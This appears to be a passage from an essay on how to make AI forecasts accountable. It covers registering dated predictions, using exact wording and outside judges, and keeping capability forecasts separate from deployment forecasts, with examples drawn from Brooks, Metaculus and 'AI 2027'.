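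Publishing forecasts before the outcome is known lets everybody see the whole list, which removes the selection that makes famous failures misleading. It doesn't make the forecasts accurate, and forecasters in the Metaculus tournament did only slightly better than chance, even with prize money. Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade them for 32 years. He is one of the few sceptics with a record that anyone can score. By his count, 19 were still open after every prediction due before 2030 had been resolved. He had marked five of those "not in my lifetime", which can't be confirmed while he is alive.

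A registered forecast needs exact wording. "AI 2027" included a graph of expected time horizons with an error in it. By February 2026, progress was at 1.04 times the pace of the curve its writers had meant to draw and 0.66 times the pace of the one they published, so the forecast was on time by the first curve and far too early by the second. A registered forecast should specify the version of the test and who will judge the result, ideally someone other than the forecaster. The "AI 2027" and State of AI Report writers grade their own forecasts.

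**Separating forecasts for capability and deployment** has the best support of the four, because it has no downside and both the table and the Metaculus tournament provide evidence of a difference. It also stops people from grading one kind of forecast as if it were the other. For example, the AI Forecast Ledger quotes Hinton's forecast about what deep learning would be able to do, then marks it wrong because the number of radiologists grew.

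Splitting the forecast doesn't mean lengthening every delay, since revenue arrived early while robotaxis arrived late. Suppose a forecaster thinks some hacking ability has a 50% chance of existing by 2028. If it does exist by then, the forecaster expects a 10% chance that ordinary firms will have adopted it and a 60% chance that criminals will have. The chance of wide use by firms is then 5%, and the chance of criminal use is 30%. A single forecast of when the ability will "arrive" would have to leave out one of these numbers.
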